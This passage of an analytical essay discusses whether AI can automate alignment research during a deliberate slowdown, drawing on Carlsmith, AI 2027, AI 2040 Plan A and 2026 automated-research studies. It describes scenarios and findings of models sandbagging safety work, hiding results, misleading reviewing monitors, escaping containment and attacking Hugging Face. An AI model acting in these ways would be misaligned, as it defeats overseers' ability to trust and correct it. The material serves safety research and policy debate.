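
Success in fields such as biology and chemistry would no longer be much evidence that models will do well in alignment either, even though alignment research uses similar skills. A model with hidden aims may have a strong reason to spoil a test that would expose it, while having no reason to spoil a cure for cancer.

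One of Carlsmith's three replies is that the first models able to do this research may not be schemers. Scheming requires long-term goals and a good understanding of the model's own situation, and he isn't sure that research requires either. A model could run experiments as a series of short tasks without having any goals for the field's future. In April 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that existing models were scheming. OpenAI's agents then attacked Hugging Face in 2026. The attack doesn't prove that the agents had long-term goals, but it makes the good behaviour of earlier models less reassuring.

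Others think that doing serious research will itself make a model untrustworthy. Soares broadly endorses the idea that a researcher has to keep asking what it is trying to do and why, and that a model that asks this may change its aims. A commenter objected that alignment research includes making sure all the pieces add up to a workable plan. If a model handles only short tasks, either people do that part or nobody does. A model that could do it would meet Carlsmith's standard for an alignment MVP, but would also need more of the long-range planning that makes scheming possible. Carlsmith replied that a model can spend five minutes judging whether a plan would achieve a goal without having that goal itself.

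His next reply is that researchers may be able to detect or prevent scheming, and that weaker models could help them learn how. Because the evidence would come mostly from experiments, this work is among the easier parts of alignment research to automate. But if the detection methods fail, the developer may wrongly conclude that its model is honest and then trust everything else the model produces.

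Carlsmith considers, as a last resort, using models that may be schemers, but only for work that people can check very thoroughly, and only until that work produces models they can trust. This wouldn't cover conceptual research, where the checks are weakest. He finds the approach frightening, and says that a developer heading towards it should first look for another plan, such as capability restraint.

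### Which ability comes first?

The sweet spot exists only if models become useful researchers before they become able to take over. Carlsmith expects that any AI able to take control from humanity could also do alignment research at the level of top experts. Such an AI would want its successors to share its aims, so it would eventually have to solve alignment itself. He infers that somebody will probably have an AI that is good enough at alignment research for at least some time before people lose control.

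That time could last two years or two days, and a late slowdown has to begin during it.

One commenter questioned whether AI would be able to do alignment research before it could take over. They suggested that a million fast-thinking AI systems with Stalin's talents would probably be better at taking power than at alignment research. History offers some support, since many people have seized control of a country without any gift for science. Carlsmith replied that there may be a range of capability in which AI can take over but can't do this research, though he didn't regard it as the central case. A slowdown in that range would give people more time, but their models would be dangerous and still bad at alignment research.

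Yudkowsky has argued that the subject matter adds to the danger, because alignment research requires knowledge of AI design, human psychology, computer security and how AI systems might fail. He thinks using AI for narrower biology work that might make adult humans more intelligent would be less dangerous, though still probably fatal. Carlsmith agrees that alignment involves more dangerous subjects than a narrow science does, but he considers the extra risk worth taking because leading models' training data already covers all of them.

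### Capability research may be easier to automate

AI companies have strong commercial reasons to solve many of these problems. A model that cheats on programming tasks is a bad alignment researcher, but also a bad capability researcher and a disappointing product. Carlsmith finds this somewhat reassuring, because poor evaluation should also slow the automation of capability research, and companies that want AI to design drugs or plan a business will have to learn to judge work that has no simple score.

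He also sees limits to that comfort. If a model's bad advice ruins a training run, the company loses time and money and tries again, but it may not get another try if bad advice gets into the safety case for a dangerous system. Companies may automate capability research long before they turn to biology and other sciences, in which case the methods for judging difficult work would be developed late in an intelligence explosion. Alignment is also a young field, with few experts and few examples of excellent work for models to learn from.

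A commenter on the essay went further, arguing that people can ultimately judge capability research by objective results, such as AI revenue or the world's production of chips and electricity, but can judge alignment only with fallible human judgement. Capability researchers can also recover from almost any failure, while alignment researchers may not be able to. The commenter concluded that capability research may be inherently easier to automate, and that no amount of work on automating alignment could remove that possibility. Because people disagree about how serious the risk is, the commenter argued, the least worried will push ahead fastest, and laws and social pressure to slow capability research seem to be the only remedy.

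Carlsmith largely agreed. He wrote that capability research may very well be easier to automate, that he was very worried about the least cautious developers, and that norms and laws would probably be important.

In a separate thread, another commenter explained how a company could profit from AI it couldn't supervise. An owner gives an AI \$100,000 and offers it a reward for turning the money into \$1 billion. Before granting the reward, the owner waits a year while lawyers and accountants look for wrongdoing. The owner doesn't need to understand any of the AI's business decisions. This works only until the AI can steal the reward or manipulate the owner, but it could produce enormous profits before then. However, nobody can judge an alignment method by waiting to see whether it fails if the failure would be a takeover.

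*AGI Ruin* contains a more abstract version of the argument. When an AI has a false belief, its predictions fail and training corrects the error. Nothing similar corrects an AI whose goals match its developers' wishes in every test but differ from them elsewhere. Yudkowsky therefore expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, a preprint, also argues that automation will probably speed up capability research, including research that makes AI better at cyberattacks, much more than alignment research. It adds that people will struggle to supervise the volume of work that automated researchers produce.

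The gap varies across alignment research, and the difficulty is in the work that has no benchmark. Public benchmarks already measure failures such as deception and sycophancy, which allowed Chen, Wen and Kirchner to set automated researchers to work on them in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

A hypothetical example shows how this affects a late slowdown. Suppose human researchers still need five years of experiments and two years of conceptual work, which they can do at the same time. Then models make experiments and capability research ten times faster but don't help with the conceptual work. The experiments now take six months, but the conceptual work still takes two years. Without a slowdown, capability research will make as much progress in those two years as it would have made in 20 years at the old pace.

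Developers therefore need a slowdown more than they would if models helped equally with everything, in which case all the alignment work would take six months. But they can also expect less from it, because a one-year slowdown would leave half of the conceptual work undone and the models would run out of useful experiments halfway through. If developers mistook the accumulating experimental results for a solution, they might resume at full speed with the most important questions still open.

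The example also weakens the argument for saving the whole slowdown until models can do research. When people have to do the conceptual work at their own speed, a month of delay before the models arrive gives them as much time as a month afterwards. The later month is more useful only if people learn something from studying the new models, or if automated experiments make it easier to judge arguments, as Carlsmith hopes.

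## How do published AI scenarios depict such a slowdown?

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, has described two slowdowns in detail. Its forecast *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has two endings. In one, an American company slows down for a few months after it catches its best model sabotaging alignment research. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the group published as its recommendation in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments slow AI down for about a decade. For part of that time they hold AI near the level of the best human experts, so that systems at that level can work on alignment.

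*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month and has two endings. In the first, which was written by repeatedly asking what would happen next, OpenBrain keeps racing and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. The slowdown ending, which splits off in October 2027, was written afterward to show a more hopeful outcome as well. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

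### The vote on Agent-4

In September 2027, OpenBrain has a new model called Agent-4. A single copy is better at AI research than any human, and the company runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed. Together they speed up progress on algorithms only about 50-fold, because they have to wait for computing power to run experiments.

Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and could separate honest claims from merely plausible ones only in a fairly narrow range of cases. It ends up pursuing success and further AI progress, and treats everything else as a constraint. OpenBrain wants it to design a successor, Agent-5, that follows the company's written rules, but Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 instead. It therefore does poor work on the small part of alignment research that might fix or expose its misalignment, and does most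 of the rest properly.

The company finds two clues. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks. Noise should make a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 was deliberately doing those tasks badly. Tools that look inside the model also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. But these tools give false alarms, and nobody can rule one out here. Kokotajlo and colleagues add in a footnote that a real company might very plausibly never catch such a model.

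The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have the previous model, Agent-3, design a more transparent system, even if it is less capable. Their opponents say that the evidence is circumstantial and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. At Agent-4's pace, two months equal more than eight years of ordinary algorithmic progress, so even a short delay seems to sacrifice a lot of progress.

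Then a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Amid the public outcry, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down. In the other ending, two members vote differently and the committee decides 6–4 to continue.

### Three months with weaker models

Before shutting Agent-4 down, OpenBrain cuts off the memory its copies share, which forces them to write to one another in English. Weaker models can read these messages, and the alignment team collects the lies in them to train a lie detector. The company also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies its expertise by five.

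The team then takes frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolates them, and asks each the same questions about its earlier research. Because the copies can't coordinate their answers, they contradict one another. The researchers discover that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to interpret the inside of a neural network and had hidden its results to use them on Agent-5. OpenBrain finally turns Agent-4 off and goes back to older models.

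In this story, people get some of their most valuable alignment research by interrogating Agent-4, the model that was sabotaging that research. They also have it help train its replacement, because AI research now moves too fast for unaided humans to keep up. Carlsmith treats relying on a model that may be scheming as a last resort.

The replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in English, and its trainers avoid rewarding reasoning that merely looks good. A series of models follows:

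| Model | When it appears | Speed-up of AI research | Can people trust it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50 times, later 70 | No. It is misaligned and people can't follow its reasoning. |
| Safer-1 | Around the end of October 2027 | 20 times | No. It is misaligned, but people can read its reasoning and would notice a plot. |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | About the same as Agent-4 in October | Yes. It is aligned and readable. |
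| Safer-3 | February 2028 | 200 times | Mostly. It is harder to read, but researchers accept the case for its safety. |
| Safer-4 | April 2028 | No figure given | Researchers disagree. It is a superintelligence. |

OpenBrain needs about three months to regain the ability Agent-4 had in October. Its progress in that time is slow only compared with Agent-4's. With a 20-fold speed-up, OpenBrain could still make five years' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress in three months.

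The important advance comes between Safer-1 and Safer-2. Hundreds of researchers try many ways of training a model, read its reasoning to see how its goals differ from the ones they intended, and try again. Safer-1 is mainly a test subject for this work. Later models do more of the research, and Safer-3 designs Safer-4.

By April, AI systems have written most of the tests and most of the argument that Safer-4 is safe. Some of the human researchers beg for more time, but OpenBrain ends the slowdown and goes ahead because DeepCent is too close behind. The researchers know that if they have made a mistake, they may not find out until it is too late.

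### What the slowdown costs

By December 2027 OpenBrain has used up its lead. It can recover only because the US government effectively closes the projects of the five American companies trailing it and sells OpenBrain most of their computing power. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share.

The Chinese government fears that this advantage will become permanent and wants both countries to slow down. Engineers on both sides have been working on ways to verify an agreement, but the two governments do nothing, because neither is convinced that these methods would expose cheating and neither wants to be seen to give in.

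DeepCent suspects that its own model has the same fault as Agent-4, but it can't slow down without falling further behind. It picks an alignment method that promises quick results, and the method fails. In July 2028 DeepCent's superintelligence secretly tells Safer-4 that it is misaligned and offers to betray China in exchange for a share of the resources in space. OpenBrain's slowdown has fixed only its own model, but humanity survives because this American AI is aligned and has the stronger position.

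### Could it have worked?

Kokotajlo and colleagues warn in an appendix to the scenario that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. They chose its events by asking what, from the situation in October 2027, would be most likely to leave humans in control. They endorse the decision to slow down instead of racing, but they don't endorse many of the other choices made in that ending.

Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of his July 2026 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast. In the scenario, OpenBrain takes roughly three months to get from a model that is sabotaging its work to one that is aligned.

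A reviewer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went further. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which gives one researcher's opinion, the reviewer admired the forecast but found "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. Several of the objections concern the timing:

- **Agent-4 would prepare for the vote.** The reviewer expects that it would have read *AI 2027*, seen that the committee might shut it down, and escaped from its data centres as a precaution. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought it would stay because OpenBrain would eventually notice an escape, and because a model that seemed aligned would be trusted with more and more anyway. But they allowed that it might leave if it expected aligning its successor to be hard or the punishment to be mild.
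- **Leaders would not react to the evidence.** There would be many warnings, all of them ambiguous, and people in charge would learn to ignore them. If they did act, they would probably ask for better supervision of the same kind of model.
- **There would be less of a lead to use up.** The reviewer sees OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as nearly level, and thinks it very wrong to imagine one company three months or more ahead of the others.
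- **A country that stopped would lose its place.** If one side rolled back its models, the other would overtake it. If both paused, some people would take models to other countries and continue there. The reviewer thinks only a worldwide moratorium would be likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to achieve even with Agent-3's help.

The reviewer also distrusts the way OpenBrain reaches Safer-2. If developers keep discarding models whose reasoning looks dangerous, they may end up with one whose reasoning only looks safe. Bowman's system of repeated checks has the same weakness. Leaving the reasoning out of the training reward reduces this risk, but choosing among finished models still creates some selection for reasoning that looks safe.

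Together, these objections suggest that waiting for proof of misalignment before slowing down is a poor plan. Agent-4 could hide the proof, and would have a strong reason to escape if it expected to fail at hiding it. The reviewer also rejects the usual reason for getting so close to the danger, which is that alignment researchers need stronger models to study. The reviewer thinks these researchers already do useful work on existing models.

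### Plan A: slowing down by agreement

People have a decade in Plan A, compared with three months in *AI 2027*. Plan A assumes the American government makes good choices throughout, while China and everyone else act as the authors expect they really would. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and wrote some of Plan A, explains the reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), where he gives his own opinions rather than the group's.

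The plan has five main stages:

1. **Find the chips.** In the late 2020s, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of AI chips and locate the existing ones. They move nearly all of them to data centres that inspectors from both countries can audit. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology would take a year or two to prepare.
2. **Stop training for a while.** *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, an unofficial guide, describes a temporary worldwide pause in new training runs while governments negotiate. Companies could probably still run the models they had.
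3. **Raise a ceiling together.** From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models again, up to a limit on capability that both countries raise at the same time.
4. **Halt.** In the mid-2030s, development stops at about the level of the most brilliant humans, and AI systems at that level work on alignment.
5. **Hand over.** Around 2040, once people are very sure that these systems are aligned, they give them the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons. Human governments still make policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

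Companies can keep researching algorithms, but they must publish the research and let outsiders use their models. The AI Futures Project calls this *total research transparency*. It advises companies against publishing the trained models themselves, because a hidden project could use them. Without an agreement, it expects only two months to pass between AI that matches top human experts and superintelligence. The halt is meant to stretch that to years.

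### Why stop at the level of top experts?

Alexander gives two reasons for this ceiling. AI systems at that level may still be similar enough to today's for current alignment methods to mostly work. If those methods fail, people should still be able to contain the systems, which he doesn't think they could do with a superintelligence. Plan A therefore stops within what Carlsmith calls the sweet spot, where models are very useful but cannot take over.

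To contain the models, data centres would have outside connections so slow that an AI would need decades to copy itself out, and guards would search visitors for storage devices. AI systems made by other companies and countries would monitor everything the models did and report anything suspicious to people. Other teams would constantly test the defences, some of them using AI systems that imitate misaligned ones.

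Developers would first make the models doing the research more trustworthy. They would use interpretability, better data and new training methods to produce expert-level models that are honest and cooperative, even if nobody could yet guarantee their behaviour in every situation. Alexander then imagines tens of billions of researcher-years going into the rest of the problem. The best result would be a new kind of AI, built on mathematics that lets people prove it is aligned or at least corrigible.

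The project's published roadmap for this research assumes much less time. Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) uses the same letters for plans that need different amounts of political support. His Plan A allows ten years for safety work, Plan B has the US government secure one to three years, and Plan C has a leading company use a lead of two to nine months. The slowdown in *AI 2027* begins with a lead at the bottom of Plan C's range.

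In a discussion under *AI 2040 Plan A*, a member of the scenario team said that they wrote the alignment roadmap for Plan C. Under that plan, the company has only a few months, which makes it harder to choose where to stop. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a company might normally stop at the lowest capability level at which it could hand alignment work over to AI. But if its safeguards fail before then, continuing to that level carries a substantial risk of an AI takeover. It could instead stop earlier, when it might no longer be able to control a smarter model. The roadmap still tentatively favors accepting some risk of losing control, to leave more of those months for making the handover safe. This argument for spending a limited delay late can therefore recommend going past the point where containment is reliable.

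### How long is the halt?

Alexander writes that people would spend "the next ~10 years" using expert-level AI to solve alignment. But he also puts the start of the halt in the mid-2030s and the handover around 2040, which leaves about five years. Ten years fits the whole slowdown better. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing the interview with Kokotajlo, describe Plan A as "roughly a decade of slower, transparent development". Superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030, so the decade includes the years when the ceiling is still rising.

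Five years is still about 30 times as long as the two months that the AI Futures Project expects without an agreement. It is also close to the delay Greenblatt wanted between fully transformative AI and wildly superhuman AI in his 2024 reply to Bowman.

The end date is less firm than the title suggests. Alexander says the intelligence explosion quickly follows the 2040 handover only for the sake of the story. He sees much less risk in waiting once trustworthy AI systems control the most dangerous weapons. He would wait until 2100 if those systems said they needed that long to be sure that superintelligence was safe.

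### Why not wait longer before the handover?

Until then, Plan A depends on two governments that don't trust each other. Alexander gives four reasons to finish within a decade or two, the last of which the scenario's authors left out of the main text:

- **Agreements collapse.** The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades.
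- **Some chips stay hidden.** The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. Either country might use the other 1.5% to build military AI in secret, and the group calculates that this would take somewhat more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion.
- **Technology improves.** If a university's computers could eventually train a dangerous model, inspectors would have too many places to check.
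- **Other dangers continue.** A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen while people wait.

The estimate for hidden chips depends on slow progress in algorithms. If the computing power needed for a given task kept halving every eight months, the rate Carlsmith cites, then after about four years a project with 1.5% of the chips could do as much as all the chips could at the start. A delay of more than ten years therefore requires the hidden project's algorithms to improve much more slowly. Plan A tries to slow such progress, and a small secret team might make less progress anyway, but the team could also read everyone else's published research.

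A passage quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* treats the failure of the agreement as a greater concern than a secret project. It gives a secret project about a 10% chance of reaching the level of top experts undetected before 2040, and puts the chance that the agreement dissolves or seriously weakens by then at about 50%.

At anything like those odds, saving the longest stop for the mid-2030s is a considerable gamble. If the agreement starts in 2030 and has the same risk of failing every year, a 50% chance of lasting ten years implies a yearly risk of nearly 7%. The agreement would then have nearly a 30% chance of failing before 2035, when the halt is only about to begin, and about an 18% chance of lasting 25 years. The yearly risk might well fall as the two governments got used to working together, or rise as AI became more valuable.

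### The two slowdowns compared

| | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | *AI 2040: Plan A* |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging alignment research | Governments realise that they can't control the race, and later reach an agreed ceiling |
| AI ability at the start | Already better than any human at AI research | Still below the level of top experts |
| Who slows | One American company, under government oversight | The United States and China, followed by the rest of the world |
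| Duration | About three months | About ten years, including a halt of about five |
| Main use of the time | People study weaker, readable models and find a better training method | AI systems at the level of top experts do most of the alignment research |
| What ends it | A rival catches up | People become very sure that the AI systems are aligned |

Plan A is much closer to a late slowdown in the sense used here. It sets the halt at a particular capability level because models at that level can do the research. OpenBrain's models can do the research too, but the company would have kept going if Agent-4 had hidden its aims better.

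Plan A also starts slowing down before models reach that level, to give governments the extra years needed to find the chips, build the monitoring equipment and settle the rules. Otherwise, they would have to do all of this in the two months between expert-level AI and superintelligence.

### If the agreement fails

AI systems need a lot of computing power to do a lot of alignment research, so Plan A has countries keep building data centres during the slowdown. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that this could make a collapse of the agreement far more dangerous. He estimates that an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks if the agreement broke down in 2033 (25 times faster), and less than a day if it broke down in 2040 (about 600 times faster).

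Companies publish their algorithmic discoveries, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. This adds to the problem because a country that left the agreement could use all the banned algorithms at once. By then, many more companies and countries would also have enough computing power to start their own intelligence explosion.

The scenario anticipates some of this and proposes *mutually assured compute destruction*. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the agreement ended, each country could quickly threaten the other's data centres, and the owner would destroy its chips before they could be captured. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, acknowledges that building so many data centres is a good idea only if faster scaling brings large benefits, verification is reliable, and the chips really are destroyed.

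Nearly all the chips would also have to be destroyed. If the speed of an intelligence explosion rises in proportion to computing power, one that began after 90% of the chips were destroyed in 2040 would still run 60 times faster than it would have without the agreement.

This is the most serious objection to how Plan A uses its time, because the authors think the agreement is about as likely as not to fail by 2040, and Davidson's figures suggest that the last years before then would be the worst time for it to fail. Plan A would still be worth trying if AI systems had made enough progress on alignment by the time it failed. But Alexander expects the first part of the systems' work to go into making them trustworthy enough to do the rest.

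### Should the stop come earlier and last longer?

The AI Futures Project describes an alternative called Plan S, in which the world immediately stops making frontier AI more capable. In the group's preferred version, people spend several years planning a safe way forward and then resume development.

The group's preference for Plan A rests on two guesses, one about how stable the agreement would be and one about whether building stronger models early in it would be useful and safe. It thinks people should prefer Plan S if the agreement would be stable and stronger models would help little with safety or be too dangerous, and Plan A if the agreement would be unstable and stronger models would be helpful and safe. The group leans towards Plan A because it thinks even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse within a decade or so. Yet it gives Plan A's agreement only about even odds of surviving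 a similar period, so the plan's advantage has to come mostly from the research that expert-level AI would do in the meantime.

They hold this view tentatively. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one author told a critic that Plan S was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A". Another commenter suggested a compromise that would heavily restrict the supply of computing power but let algorithms keep improving. The commenter thought this could often gain 15 to 30 years on its own, and an author counted it among about five plans that could compete with Plan A. The compromise would leave less computing power for a sudden intelligence explosion, but also less for automated alignment research.

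People who wanted a longer stop disagreed about what it would be for. One commenter asked why Plan S left out raising human intelligence, which Yudkowsky and Soares also favour. The commenter thought people might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon, and wanted smarter people to decide whether to build superintelligence at all. The author replied that enhancement was one of several ways to prepare, alongside better public reasoning and tools such as lie detectors that anyone could inspect. He added that enhanced people might just race faster, and thought it almost impossible to raise a whole population's intelligence within 30 years.

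Another critic objected that Plan A concentrates on large data centres while researchers keep sharing ideas. This critic argued that an efficient enough algorithm could make superintelligence possible on modest hardware, and so wanted laws against spreading new discoveries. An author replied that such laws would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems were safe, but was open to them with enough political support. Another commenter pointed out that if the American and Chinese governments kept a powerful algorithm between themselves, each could run it on chips hidden from the other.

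The critic had little faith in what alignment researchers at AI companies would do with extra time, and mainly wanted the delay itself. Someone who expects automated alignment research to fail has no particular reason to wait for it before slowing down.

### What happens during the halt

Some objections concern the years at the ceiling. One person quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* thinks that a million AI systems as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann would escape political control however closely people watched them. If so, the ceiling is too high, and the halt takes place in what Carlsmith calls the spicy zone. Alexander answers with the containment described above. The scenario's authors don't claim this is certain to work, and they worry most that a harmful AI design would get past every safeguard.

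Even if the AI systems were well contained, people would still have to judge the research. A commenter on the scenario doubted that AI systems would be philosophically competent enough for the decisions Plan A gives them. An author agreed that such competence "may be very difficult and not happen by default" and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. The author hoped that many people would have access to roughly human-level AI for many years, which should give them time to notice poor reasoning. The long halt therefore allows more research and also gives people time to check conceptual work, which automation may not make much faster.

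It is also unclear who would decide when the halt should end. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, argues that the agreement covers in detail how governments would see each other's computing power but has no real procedures for making decisions. The AI Futures Project itself says the two countries would look at each other's research, talk about anything they disliked, and perhaps agree to ban it. That may be enough to keep a ceiling in place, since either side could refuse to raise it, but it helps less if one government is convinced that alignment is solved and the other isn't.

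*What Plan A Cannot Verify* objects on ethical grounds that the halt would confine minds equal to the best human experts for several years, for the convenience of humans. It notes that the scenario's main text works out the economic effects of this confinement in detail but not the moral ones. The paper doesn't conclude that the halt is wrong. But a footnote in the scenario acknowledges that these AI systems would steer the world in a different direction if they could, so the plan depends on research by systems that might prefer a different outcome.

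The authors don't expect governments to adopt Plan A. According to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026), they give it a 3% to 15% chance and consider Plan D the most likely path, at 25% to 50%. In Greenblatt's version of Plan D, a small team inside an AI company tries to reduce the risk with whatever computing power it can get, and nobody arranges a slowdown.

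## Have models reached that level, and has anyone slowed because of it?

By the autumn of 2026, AI agents could do useful alignment research on problems where a test score showed whether they had succeeded. They did badly in a study that gave them open-ended research questions instead. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training that summer, but neither gave its models' research ability as the main reason.

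### Alignment research with a score

In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and other faults in language models with very little human help. A month later, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reported that agents outperformed human researchers on the problem from OpenAI's 2023 experiment, training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Leike co-authored the second paper.

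In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten problems in small language models. Eight were sycophancy, deception, hallucination, false confidence, social bias, privacy violations, power seeking and reward hacking. The other two were vulnerability to jailbreaks, in which users disguise a harmful request, and to prompt injections, in which outsiders hide instructions in material the model is reading.

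The agents worked on one problem at a time:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five others each chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring model read the code. It rejected methods that used test questions or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it.
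5. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(trained model's score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

Each problem had three to five tests. Chen and colleagues combined the share of the gap closed on each test using a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. With two tests, for example, a method that closed 81% of the gap on one and 1% on the other would score 9% instead of 41%. An agent therefore had little to gain from doing well on only one test.

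The agents made progress on all ten problems. Their top methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic, where two of the three researchers worked, reported that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem.

### The comparison with people

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten problems. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to devise a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, and the agents took about six hours on average to get ahead. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

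Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents could look at a score and try something else. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had a random error of about 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it is.

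For deception, Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. But the figure for people is the average of six researchers' proposals, while the figure for the agents averages the final results of several runs, each the product of many attempts. Anthropic also reported that Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one, so most of the agents' apparent advantage comes from comparing their best methods with the average human proposal.

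In another test, 30 runs started from a human idea, and in 30 others the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so the agents may not need an experienced person to choose a direction for them on problems like these. They do seem to need the published research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a known technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey, the share of the gap that the agents closed on sycophancy fell from 29% to 21%, though they tried this only once.

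### A weaker model aligning a stronger one

Christiano and Leike had both wanted each model to help align the next. Chen and colleagues ran a small version of this, in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten failures at once without making any significantly worse. It could create training data but not invent new training methods.

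In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had been through all of Anthropic's alignment training. The data for the best solution contained only about 2,400 examples.

This result is encouraging, but Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same kind of automated audit that measured its success. Anthropic's training also has to address problems outside the ten. And the two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index, so the result is only weak evidence about whether a model could align a much stronger successor.

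### Cheating and slow experiments

Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26, the agent reran the same method in the hope of a better score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the model that was reviewing its plan. One agent planned to imitate the format of a sycophancy test, which the rules forbade, and reasoned that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern". None of the confirmed cases of cheating became a reported result.

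Opus 4.8 still tends to write such plans down, which helped the monitor find them. Anthropic warned that future models might not do so. A model with aims of its own would also have a stronger motive to hide its reasoning than an agent trying to raise a score.

The agents could make many attempts because each needed only half an hour of training. But some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. If each test took two days, an agent would have had time for only one attempt in the whole experiment. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Automated alignment research could therefore appear to progress fastest on the problems that matter least to a developer trying to supervise a very capable agent.

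The agents also need a test, so they can't improve a model's score on a failure that nobody has noticed or that is too rare to measure. In Carlsmith's classification, all of this is research that people can check with a number, which is the easiest kind to automate.

### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 a harder assignment. They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. It had to investigate each question and write its own paper. One or two of the original authors, who had already spent months on the problem, then graded that paper.

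One question, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was about how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given unfamiliar data.

For each question, the agent had six days, \$3,000 worth of model use and access to processors for experiments. It surveyed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Nine of the eleven colleagues who gave a prediction had expected it to get stuck in errors it couldn't fix. But the judges rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

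The agent started with ideas similar to the original authors'. It then tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours. For the personas paper, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. For the other paper, it tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". In both cases, the agent left more than half of its budget for model use unspent.

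The agent could also ask a separate reviewing agent to assess its drafts. The reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the same faults as the human judges. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, although it needed to change its approach. This gives some support to Leike's view that judging research is easier than producing it. However, both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the reviewer would have rejected good work too.

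Bowkis and colleagues write mainly about undetected errors, but they also mention a simpler failure, in which researchers find no solution and developers know it. The agent's two papers failed in this less dangerous way. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results, and the judges saw the faults clearly. But those judges already knew a good deal about the answers, an advantage that developers would not have when reviewing new research on how to align a superintelligence.

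Two papers are a very small sample. The judges also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Their result describes what models could do around the middle of 2026, and they plan to test more recent models, including Claude Opus 5.

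Experiments could help answer both questions, so the agents fell short on the kind of research that Carlsmith wants to automate first, before conceptual work. Neither study asked an agent to judge whether a whole safety strategy would succeed, so models could have been better at this than the studies suggest, but the studies provide no evidence of it.

### How OpenAI measured its research intern

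In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern, based on its own definition and data. By "intern" it meant a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.
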